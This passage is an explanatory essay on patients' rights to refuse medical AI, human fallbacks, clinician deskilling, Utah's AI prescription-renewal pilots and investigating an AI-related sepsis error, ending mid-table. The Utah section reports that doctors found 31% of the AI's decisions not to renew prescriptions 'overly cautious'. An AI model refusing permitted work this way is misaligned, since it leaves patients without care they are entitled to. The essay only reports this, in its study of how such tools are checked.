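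Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but only for certain high-risk uses. Someone who waited because an emergency triage tool ranked her low might be able to ask what part the tool played. According to van Kolfschooten, Article 86 excludes decisions made with AI medical devices, so it would not help most patients whose scans were read with AI. *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) proposes a specific right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact.

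The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The Act loosened the rules for many automated decisions but kept tighter restrictions on those that use health data. It also lets people ask for human intervention in significant automated decisions and contest them. A British patient can therefore object when software makes such a decision alone, but the Act does not let her stop her doctor from using software.

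### Reaching a person in California

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to add a disclaimer when generative AI produces a message about a patient's health. They must also explain clearly how to contact a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. The law does not limit how long the patient may have to wait for an answer.

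Neither requirement applies once a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. If a nurse checks an AI-drafted explanation of a blood test and sends it, the patient may never learn that AI wrote it. That may not bother a patient who wanted a human to check the message, but it doesn't meet the needs of a patient who wanted to know whether AI was used.

A newer law on customer service, AB 1609, does set a time limit. From January 1, 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must either make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of a request or give the customer an appointment within one business day. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) exempts hospitals for communications about patient care, appointments, referrals, billing or similar matters. Californians may therefore have a stronger legal claim to speak to a person about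 a faulty product than about their medical care.

The exemption covers only licensed hospitals, so a large telehealth company may have to meet the 15-minute standard. Even then, the person who answers does not have to be a clinician and may be unable to change the patient's care.

### Ploug and Holm's case for refusal

None of these laws gives patients a general right to keep AI out of their care. Thomas Ploug, a professor of data and AI ethics at Aalborg University in Denmark, and the bioethicist Søren Holm have argued since 2020 that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI.

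One reason given for human-only care is that doctors help patients work out what they want. For example, a man with slow-growing prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, which could leave him incontinent, and regular monitoring. He may not know which he prefers until he has talked it through. If software recommends the option with the longest expected survival, its recommendation rests on the assumption that survival matters most to him. This is a good reason for him to talk to a doctor, but a weaker reason to ban the software, because the doctor can have that conversation and still use the software's estimate.

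Ploug and Holm also cite bias and the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached its answer. Temsah and colleagues agree that refusal can be rational if the patient's group was poorly represented in the data used to build or test the tool. Doctors can be biased too, and can't always explain their hunches. The argument for refusing AI is therefore strongest when the hospital has no figures on how the tool performs for patients like her, and weaker when it has good ones.

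Their remaining reason is that patients may have rational concerns about how AI will change society. A patient might fear that doctors will forget how to work without AI. Her refusal alone won't prevent that, just as a single vote is unlikely to decide an election, but this doesn't make her concern irrational.

*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to Ploug and Holm, accepts their conclusion but objects to basing it on the patient's rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This objection is persuasive, since hospitals do not ask a man who refuses a blood transfusion to prove that his religious beliefs are reasonable. Staff should ask why a patient objects to AI so that they can find an arrangement that satisfies her, without judging whether her reason is good enough.

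#### If the AI gives better care

The most obvious objection is that a patient may harm herself by refusing AI. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists without it, so a woman who refuses AI is slightly less likely to have a cancer detected.

Adults are allowed to take larger risks than that. Screening her without AI is second-best, but it is safer than offering her nothing, because if the clinic refuses, she may skip screening altogether and lose a much larger chance of having a cancer found. This argument is less convincing when a parent refuses AI for a child, because the child did not choose the risk. It also does not oblige a doctor to do something unsafe, such as operating without a scan when the only one available was made with AI's help.

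#### If other patients pay for it

Human-only care can take time from other patients. Suppose a clinic screens 500 women a week and a radiologist must do one extra reading for each woman who refuses AI. If one woman in 100 refuses, the radiologists have five more scans to read each week, which will hardly delay anyone. If one in three refuses, they have about 167 more, and everyone's results may be late.

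A clinic could deal with this by letting women who refuse AI wait longer for their results. Temsah and colleagues say refusal should not lead to coercion, disadvantage or reduced care, yet they list slower review among the consequences a doctor should explain. These positions are compatible if the delay is no longer than the shortage of radiologists requires, but adding a week to discourage people from asking would be a penalty.

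The objection that requests for human-only care would overwhelm a hospital justifies limits on a burdensome alternative, but not a refusal to turn off a tool that staff can easily do without. The hospital also needs evidence for the objection. If it has had three requests in a year, it can't reasonably claim that granting them would overwhelm it.

#### If the tool cannot be separated

Some AI is built into equipment that the hospital can't use without it. A right to refuse such a tool is in effect a right to refuse the whole service, which patients mostly have already. This limits what the hospital can offer, but it doesn't justify calling every tool inseparable, so staff need to work out which ones are.

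#### Later proposals

Ploug and Holm later proposed other rights that would be easier to provide. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they argue for a second opinion that need not come from a physician. A separately developed AI system could presumably provide it, which might reassure a patient who doubts one product but would not help a patient who wants a person. Two systems trained on similar data could also make the same mistake.

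Holm's lecture slides, *AI threat to autonomy* (2024), still included a right to receive "human only" care. The following year, Ploug and his co-authors called for patients to have rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening that used publicly available data without their consent, according to the press release *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025). They also complained that the AI Act's focus on risk overlooks differences in what patients value. A patient who could withdraw consent to each tool separately would have much of what Holm meant by human-only care.

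### Sorting the tools before anyone asks

A doctor cannot work out during a ten-minute appointment which AI tools a patient can avoid. The hospital should do this in advance, by listing every AI tool that affects patients and deciding what staff would do without each one.

Staff can stop using some AI tools immediately. If a patient refuses note-taking software, the doctor types the notes. If she doesn't want AI-drafted messages, a nurse writes to her. These changes take a few minutes and carry little medical risk, so the hospital should grant such requests without asking for a reason.

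Other tools can be replaced, but doing so has drawbacks. If a hospital uses AI as the second reader of a scan, another radiologist can do that job instead, but the patient may wait longer and the result may be less accurate. Staff should offer the replacement if they can provide it safely within a reasonable time. Otherwise, they should tell the patient that they can't provide it and whether another hospital can.

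A scanner records raw signals, and software reconstructs an image from them. If that software uses AI, there may be no other image for a radiologist to read. Some scanners can also use an older method, but it may need a longer scan or more radiation to produce an equally clear image. In that case, the patient has to ask for the older method before the scan, because afterwards the raw signals may not be good enough for it.

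A tool can also run without anyone seeing its output. A sepsis model may score every patient on a ward, and the hospital may be able to hide one patient's score but not stop the model from calculating it. Hiding the score would satisfy a patient who wants her nurse to make an independent judgment, but not one who objects to the use of her data, and staff should not tell her that the tool is off.

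A doctor who has seen the AI's answer can't forget it, so a patient who then asks for a human-only diagnosis needs another doctor who has not seen it.

The hospital should also ask about ordinary safety software. A patient who refuses AI probably does not mean to turn off the warning that she is allergic to penicillin. Many such warnings follow fixed rules and are not AI, but she may not know that.

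### What to tell the patient and record

Temsah and colleagues recommend telling patients what the AI does, whether identifiable information leaves the institution, how thoroughly a human reviews the output and what remains uncertain. For a patient considering refusal, the most useful facts are usually how long the human-only alternative takes and how accurate it is.

Staff should give the patient any figures they have. "Your results will take three weeks instead of one" is more useful than "there may be a delay". If nobody has compared the tool with human-only care, or tested it on patients like her, the doctor should say so. Telling her without evidence that the AI is safer would put unfair pressure on her.

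The record should include the tools the patient refused, the tools still in use, how long the refusal lasts, and what staff told her about delay and accuracy. Temsah and colleagues would also record her reasons. These can help the next clinician, but the patient should be free not to give any.

A patient's refusal of AI should appear as a flag whenever someone orders a test or opens a tool that the refusal covers. If it is recorded only in the doctor's notes, the radiographer who takes the scan may never see it. Staff should word the flag neutrally, because a label such as "non-compliant" could make the next doctor treat the patient as difficult.

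#### Emergencies

If a patient arrives unconscious and nobody knows of a refusal, doctors can generally give urgent treatment using their normal tools. In some hospitals, for example, software checks brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts the stroke team. The patient could lose brain tissue if staff turned the software off until relatives arrived.

A conscious patient who understands the situation can still refuse the AI tool. There is no time to discuss data contracts, so the doctor should tell her in a sentence or two what the tool does and how long it would take to manage without it, then respect her answer if a safe alternative exists.

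An earlier refusal is harder to interpret. A woman who turned down note-taking software at a routine appointment probably was not thinking about a stroke. It is also unclear whether the law would treat refusing a tool the same way as an advance refusal of treatment. The hospital can avoid much of this doubt by asking her, when she first refuses, whether she wants the refusal to apply if her life is in danger.

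### One request, tool by tool

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic for breast screening and says she wants no AI. The nurse asks what worries her. She has read about hospitals recording patients and doesn't want a company to have recordings of her voice. She also wants people, not software, to look for cancer in her scan.

The nurse opens the clinic's list and finds four tools that would normally be part of the visit.

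| Tool | What the clinic can do | What the nurse tells her | What she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking software | Leave it off | The nurse will type the notes | Refuses it |
| Drafted result letter | Have a nurse write it | The letter may take one more day | Refuses it |
| AI support in reading the scan | Have two radiologists read it without AI | Results will take three weeks instead of one; a large Swedish trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without | Refuses it |
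| Image reconstruction | Nothing, because the machine has no other method | The software runs inside the machine and sends nothing to the manufacturer | Accepts it |

The nurse adds that the Swedish figures may not match the clinic's own, and that some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. She then asks whether the woman would accept AI in an emergency. The woman says she would, and the nurse records her answers.

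Two weeks later, the radiologists see a suspicious shadow and refer her to a hospital for a biopsy. The hospital's laboratory uses AI to help examine tissue, which nobody discussed at the screening clinic. Because she refused AI there, the hospital should ask her again before the biopsy. She may feel differently now that she might have cancer, and the accuracy figures for reading mammograms don't apply to the laboratory's tool.

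If the nurse had not asked what the woman meant, she might have turned off the note-taking software and assumed the matter was settled. Or she might have told the woman that the clinic couldn't screen her without AI, which was true of only one of the four tools.

### AI note-taking and consent

AI note-taking software records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that one such product, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year. Patients in several states have sued over how hospitals introduced this software, even though it should be the easiest kind of AI to refuse.

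#### The allegations against Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, says he learned only from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment. The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented. His lawsuit alleges that neither was true and that Abridge automatically inserted such statements into patients' charts (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

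California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. According to the lawsuit, Sharp gave patients no notice and no chance to opt out. When Saucedo complained, the clinic allegedly apologised, confirmed the recording and told him the file could stay on the company's servers for about a month.

The plaintiff estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients after it began using Abridge in April 2025. The suit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to an article on ArcaMax. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 patients, damages would total $500 million. That figure is theoretical because the plaintiff still has to prove the allegations and get permission to represent the other patients. Sharp said it cannot comment on pending litigation.

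If the allegation about the notes is true, it is more serious than failing to ask for consent, because a hospital would use the chart to show that a patient had agreed. A sentence that the software adds to every note proves only that the software ran. The consent field should stay blank until a person has asked the patient and entered the answer, and the recording should not start before then.

#### When patients know about the tool but not the data

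Other lawsuits concern how much a patient needs to know. TechTarget reports that patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in April 2026 over recordings allegedly made with Abridge without consent. In November, a patient sued Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania. According to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, the plaintiff accepts that patients were told about an AI tool, but alleges that nobody told them their conversations would go to Abridge or that the company could keep them for commercial purposes.

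Later that month, a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over recordings of her two children's visits. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes similar allegations that an AI company kept the recordings or transcripts and used data from the visits to improve its products. Here consent should have come from a parent rather than the patient, and a child may later object to what a parent accepted.

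These are all allegations, but they show why "we use AI to help with notes" is a poor basis for consent. A patient may be happy for software to write down her symptoms but not want a company to keep a recording of her voice. What hospitals tell patients about recordings also varies, even when they use the same product. Kaiser Permanente says it keeps Abridge recordings for no more than 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI models, while Sharp allegedly told Saucedo about a month. Each hospital therefore has to check its own contract.

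#### Pressure on patients and therapists

Kaiser also says that nobody is recorded without their knowledge and consent. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker and patient at Kaiser, gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026). Her doctor announced the use of the software without asking her permission. She refused after a moment and the doctor stopped recording, but she sensed discomfort afterwards and later changed doctors.

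Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist in Oakland, told American Community Media for the same article that patients often hear that the software will reduce their doctor's burnout and give the doctor more time for family. A patient who hears this may feel guilty about refusing. Marcucci-Morris is not a neutral source, since she is a union steward and sits on a bargaining committee, but a hospital can easily check its own script for this kind of pressure.

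She also said that managers often recommend Abridge to therapists who are under investigation for late notes. If so, a patient's refusal could take up time her therapist does not have. A hospital that wants patients to answer freely should give clinicians enough time to write notes without AI and should not count a patient's refusal against the clinician.

State rules on AI note-taking vary. PYMNTS reports that Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, while Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has no specific rule on notifying patients about AI note-taking. California's SB 903 would have required informed consent before AI recorded or transcribed psychotherapy, and a checkbox buried in the terms of use would not have counted, according to Holland & Knight. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, leaving therapy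 patients with the general rules on recording and medical privacy.

A clinician can properly ask for consent to record in under a minute. She should say that the software records the whole conversation, and explain which company receives the recording, how long the company keeps it and whether it may use it for anything else. Then she should ask whether the patient agrees, say she is happy to type instead, and wait for an answer. The patient should also be able to stop the recording partway through, for example before talking about her marriage.

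The hospital could check whether staff ask permission to record by phoning 50 patients within a day or two of their appointments. Some will have forgotten, but if all 50 charts record consent and 20 patients say nobody asked, the hospital should stop relying on its charts as proof of consent.

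## Keeping a human service able to take over

A clinic may be able to find a human for the few patients who refuse AI, but when a tool breaks down, every patient needs a human at once.

### When a hospital needs its fallback

An outage is the easiest failure to notice, and it can stop several systems at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. Older software on the same computers would have been unusable too.

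A faulty update to the AI tool itself is harder to spot, because the tool keeps running. If a new version of a sepsis model stops reading one laboratory's results, it may raise fewer alerts, and it will look as if fewer patients have sepsis. The hospital then has to turn it off and recheck the patients the tool has scored since the update.

A hospital may also withdraw a tool permanently because it failed a test or its maker stopped supporting it. The hospital usually has some warning, but staff can't cover the tool's work through overtime indefinitely. Patients' refusals rise slowly, so a hospital that counts the requests can anticipate the increase.

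### What the fallback consists of

Suppose a sepsis model monitors a ward of 30 patients. Without it, nurses could take each patient's vital signs, add up a warning score on paper and call a doctor when the total is too high. At five minutes a patient, one round takes 2.5 hours, and six rounds a day take 15 hours, or nearly two eight-hour shifts. Nurses do some of this work anyway, but if the hospital cut their hours when it bought the model, it would have to restore those hours at short notice.

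If the fallback is paper, staff should print the patient list at every change of shift, since they may not be able to print it once the network is down. If the fallback is an older program, someone has to keep its drug lists and patient data up to date.

Staff also need a written trigger for switching. For an outage, this could be 15 minutes without a new score. For a faulty update, the hospital can watch the number of alerts. The model in the earlier example raised about 135 alerts per 1,000 patients, so fewer than 100 or more than 170 among 1,000 similar patients would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The total can be normal even when the model is failing for one group of patients, so the hospital could also send it an invented patient with obvious sepsis every hour and switch if no alert comes back.

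Whoever has the authority to turn the tool off on a shift should also be able to start the fallback, because otherwise the ward may end up with neither.

A rehearsal shows whether these arrangements work. Once a quarter, a ward could run a shift without the tool while the model keeps scoring patients in the background. One clinician would watch the hidden scores and step in if the ward missed someone in danger. The hospital would learn how long the manual work takes and what the nurses miss. It should hold some rehearsals at night or on a weekend, when fewer staff are on duty and working without the tool is harder.

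### Whether clinicians keep their unaided skill

A fallback also depends on people who can still do the work. Deskilling occurs when clinicians become less able to work unaided because they regularly use an automated aid. The main evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the video during the examination. One standard measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

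Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

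The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

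Another figure from the study adds to the doubt. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, no better than the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. In examinations without AI, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

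A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients there was no clear change from the start.

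This is only partly reassuring. The result for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough that their true rate could have fallen to about 23%, almost as large a drop as in Poland. They also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

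The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. If they are right, the Norwegian result is a better guide to what happens after a hospital withdraws a tool, and the Polish result is a better guide to what happens in an outage, when doctors who have been using AI suddenly have to work without it.

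A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may simply have improved with practice over such a long period. In Sánchez's review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, the Polish study was the only direct evidence of deskilling.

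Many doctors worry about skill loss, though this evidence neither justifies the worry nor rules it out. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% had at least some concern about it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, 70% were concerned about current medical students and residents, but only 28% were concerned about themselves, rising to 35% among early-career doctors. The survey measured opinion, and people are poor judges of their own decline, so the 28% is a poor measure of how many doctors are losing skill.

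Regular days without AI may not be enough to protect doctors' skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the months when their detection rate fell, so if the effect was real, that much practice did not prevent it. As well as scheduling these days, a hospital should therefore measure doctors' unaided performance on them and act if it drops.

### One week without AI in breast screening

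In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support cut the number of readings by about 44%, mostly because one radiologist read scans that two would otherwise have read. A service that reduced its staff to match could quickly have too few radiologists to take over if the AI became unavailable.

A programme that screens 100,000 women a year, with two readings each, needs 200,000 readings. If AI reduces that by 44%, it needs 112,000, so about 88% of the women get one reading and 12% get two. If the programme then cuts its staff to match, its radiologists can do about 2,150 readings a week. In a week without AI, two readings for each of about 1,920 women would take nearly 3,850, about 1,700 more than the radiologists can do.

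The gap is about 28 hours of work at one minute per reading, or 56 hours at two minutes. Few radiologists can read mammograms well for eight hours a day. If each reads for four hours, the lower estimate comes to seven extra reader-days in one week.

| Response | What it takes | What happens to the women |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff | 28 to 56 reader hours, almost 80% more than the usual week's reading | Results arrive on time, with two readings each |
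| Delay | No extra work during the outage | About 850 women wait |
| Single reading | About 1,920 readings, which the existing staff can do | Results arrive on time, but some cancers may go unnoticed |

Extra staff are the best option if the programme can find them. Overtime might cover part of the gap, and a neighbouring programme could lend readers unless it has lost the same software.

Letting scans wait creates less work if the AI comes back, because the scans then need only about 950 readings. Radiologists working 10% more than usual would still take over four weeks to do them.

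The risk of single reading depends on how many extra cancers the second reader finds. At the detection rate of two radiologists working without AI in MASAI, double reading would find about ten cancers in this week's group. If one in ten of those were found only because of the second reader, single reading would miss about one.

For a short outage, the programme could combine these responses. Radiologists would read every scan once during the week and call back the women whose scans looked suspicious. The programme would hold the clear results until the AI returned and picked out the scans that needed a second reading. At the usual 12%, radiologists would have about 230 second readings to do, which would take about four hours at a minute each. MASAI did not test the AI in this order, so the programme should test this approach on old scans beforehand.

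None of this helps if the AI is permanently unavailable. The programme would be short of 88,000 readings a year, or nearly 1,500 hours at one minute each. Training new breast radiologists takes years, so a programme that lets its readers go as soon as it adopts the AI will find the tool very hard to withdraw, however badly it performs later. It is safer to keep most of the readers at first and give them other breast imaging work that they can drop in an emergency.

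### Utah's prescription renewals

In some services a human sees the case only if something goes wrong. AB 1979 will bar California's hospitals from letting AI perform licensed functions independently, but Utah is testing AI that does so. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules while a company tries out a product. Under this law, Doctronic, which offers chatbot medical advice and video visits with doctors, uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions.

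In January, a doctor still had to approve every renewal in the pilot. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", but that was the pilot's eventual aim.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the software finds no problem, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of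 about 190 drugs still included some risky ones, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

#### Who can call in a doctor

The software must pass a case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the case falls outside its guidelines, looks complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

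The agreement promises immediate attention in urgent cases but sets no time limit for the others. If the software can't match the patient to the prescription or read the label at the start, it gives her an email address for technical support instead of passing her to a doctor, even if she has only two tablets left and needs a prescriber.

#### How the human checks shrink

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the drug. From then on, doctors check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so they will probably miss a rare dangerous mistake by the software.

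The first 250 cases can't rule out such mistakes either, because even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Including the renewals that the second doctor approved raises the figure to 97%. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew "overly cautious".

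The 97% figure is generous because one approval outweighs one doubt. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were checking the AI's decisions, so some may have deferred to those decisions. Utah has since started an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more, which would reduce needless referrals but could let through some cases a doctor should see.

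About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited.

#### The licensing board's objection

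On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that every refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that check can stay on outdated treatment for years.

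The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the AI asks about those same matters and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it does not answer the board's objection to the later phases, when a doctor will see most renewals late or not at all. The state later dropped two drugs from the list and formed a working group with the board.

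#### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercises. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI issues first prescriptions, for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then check at least 10% a month.

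Nolla's terms usefully set a pass mark for moving to the next phase, while Doctronic's agreement only lists what the company must measure. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with its reviewers and miss no patient who should have gone straight to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short. Even a perfect score would prove little, though, if only ten of the first 100 patients should go to a doctor.

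### Proposals to make autonomous AI permanent

Utah has waived only its own rules, and Holland & Knight point out that federal law on prescriptions still applies. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress, would change that law so that an AI system could count as a practitioner who can prescribe, if the state had authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill has not passed. It does not require a human fallback, so the states and the FDA would decide whether to require one.

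The Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank in Texas, has proposed a model law that states could use to license autonomous AI. A licence would be a bigger step than Utah's pilots, which the state can end at any time and which last a year unless it extends them. A state that issues licences should keep the power to suspend one quickly, and should make sure beforehand that patients could get care elsewhere if it did.

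#### Access and the shortage of clinicians

The best argument for these services is that many patients have no doctor within easy reach. Doctronic's proposal to Utah, which is part of the agreement, cites reporting that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Without the AI, a patient whose blood pressure tablets run out may go untreated for a month. The services can also be cheaper. HealthDay reports that Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

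Doctors' groups reply that a shortage doesn't make the software safe. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said AI practising alone should have to meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doubted it could. That demand is fair, but for a patient with no doctor, the right comparison is with what happens if nobody renews her prescription.

National Nurses United has argued more broadly that patients have a right to person-to-person nursing care and that employers use AI to replace skilled staff. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, just as Doctronic has an interest in selling its product. But the union's point about staffing applies to the fallback, because a service that saves money by employing fewer clinicians has fewer available to take over when the AI stops.

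Suppose an AI renewal service grows to 10,000 requests a month and passes 28% of them to doctors, the share that Doctronic's AI declined to renew. At five minutes each, those 2,800 cases take about 230 hours a month. If the AI fails, all 10,000 requests need a human, and reviewing them takes more than 800 hours. Many patients would turn to the overstretched local clinics that the service was meant to relieve. Before letting the company that runs the service reduce its human checks, a state should ask it to name the doctors who would cover a week-long outage and require it to rehearse one.

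## Escalating and investigating an AI-related error

Staff can switch to a fallback only once they know a tool is failing, and the first sign may be a patient who has become much sicker. In a hypothetical case, a 79-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at 9 p.m., weak and confused. Her temperature is 38.6°C, but the nurse types 36.8. At 10 p.m. the hospital's sepsis model gives her a score of 41, below the alert threshold of 60. At 11 p.m. the laboratory reports a high lactate, a sign that her organs may be short of oxygen. The result appears in her chart but never reaches the model, because the hospital changed the test's code nine days earlier.

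At 11:30 a doctor opens a patient's chart and sees a green label, "low sepsis risk", beside a dangerously low blood pressure of 86/48. He concludes that she is dehydrated, orders fluids and admits her to a ward. At 6 a.m. she collapses, and another doctor recognises sepsis. She dies two days later.

### The first hour

The doctor who finds her at 6 a.m. should examine her afresh, treat her without using the score, and tell the rest of the team to disregard it. Meanwhile, a nurse can call whoever has the authority on that shift to switch off the model.

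Before anyone knows what went wrong, that person has to judge whether the same fault could be harming other patients and whether the wards can manage without the model. A mistyped temperature affects one patient, but a lost laboratory result could come from a fault that affects everyone who has the test. If staff can't rule out a shared fault within the hour, they should start scoring patients on paper. This may turn out to be unnecessary and take up some nursing hours that morning, but a hidden fault could kill patients.

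The hospital could hide the "low risk" label, which may have wrongly reassured the doctor, and keep the model's alerts, which are still worth answering even with a test result missing. If the model were raising large numbers of false alerts, turning it off altogether would be safer.

These decisions are easier if the hospital has written down beforehand which events trigger them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose that after any serious or recurring event, staff should contain the problem, investigate and report it, correct it and retest the tool. If that fails, the hospital should return to an earlier version or withdraw the tool. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that such procedures reduce harm to patients.

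### Saving the evidence

The patient's chart won't show everything the investigators need, and some of the evidence can disappear within hours.

| What to save | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| The model's version, settings and alert threshold | The maker may update the software overnight |
| The inputs as the model received them, with times | Someone may correct the temperature, and the chart contains a lactate result that the model never had |
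| The score and when the model produced it | A newer score may replace it |
| What the screen showed, including colours and warnings | The same page may look different the next day |
| What the doctor opened, ordered and wrote, and when | People remember events differently once they know the outcome |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Because updates are common, the hospital should write to the maker the same morning and ask it to keep the version and its logs.

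According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU's AI Act requires the maker to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes, even to fix the fault. The hospital can hide the label or switch the model off to protect patients without destroying evidence, because neither step normally alters the software.

With a language model, staff also need to save the exact prompt and the full answer. The same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, so running it again doesn't show what the doctor read.

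### Telling the family

A senior doctor should talk to the woman's daughter on the first day, before anyone has found the cause. In England, hospitals have a legal duty to tell patients or their families about a serious safety incident as soon as reasonably practicable, and to apologise.

The doctor might tell her, "Your mother had sepsis and we missed it last night. A computer program rated her risk as low, and we think it was missing a test result. We don't know yet how much that mattered." He should then name a person she can call and a date by which she will hear more. He shouldn't blame the software or his colleague, because he would still be guessing.

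He should also ask what she noticed. If she says her mother was shivering in the car, the investigators have a reason to question the normal temperature in the chart.

### Separating the causes

The investigators first run the saved version of the model on the saved inputs. If the score isn't 41, they haven't reproduced what was running that night. If it is, they can correct one thing at a time and see what changes.

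| Possible cause | Test | Result | Would the outcome have differed without it? |
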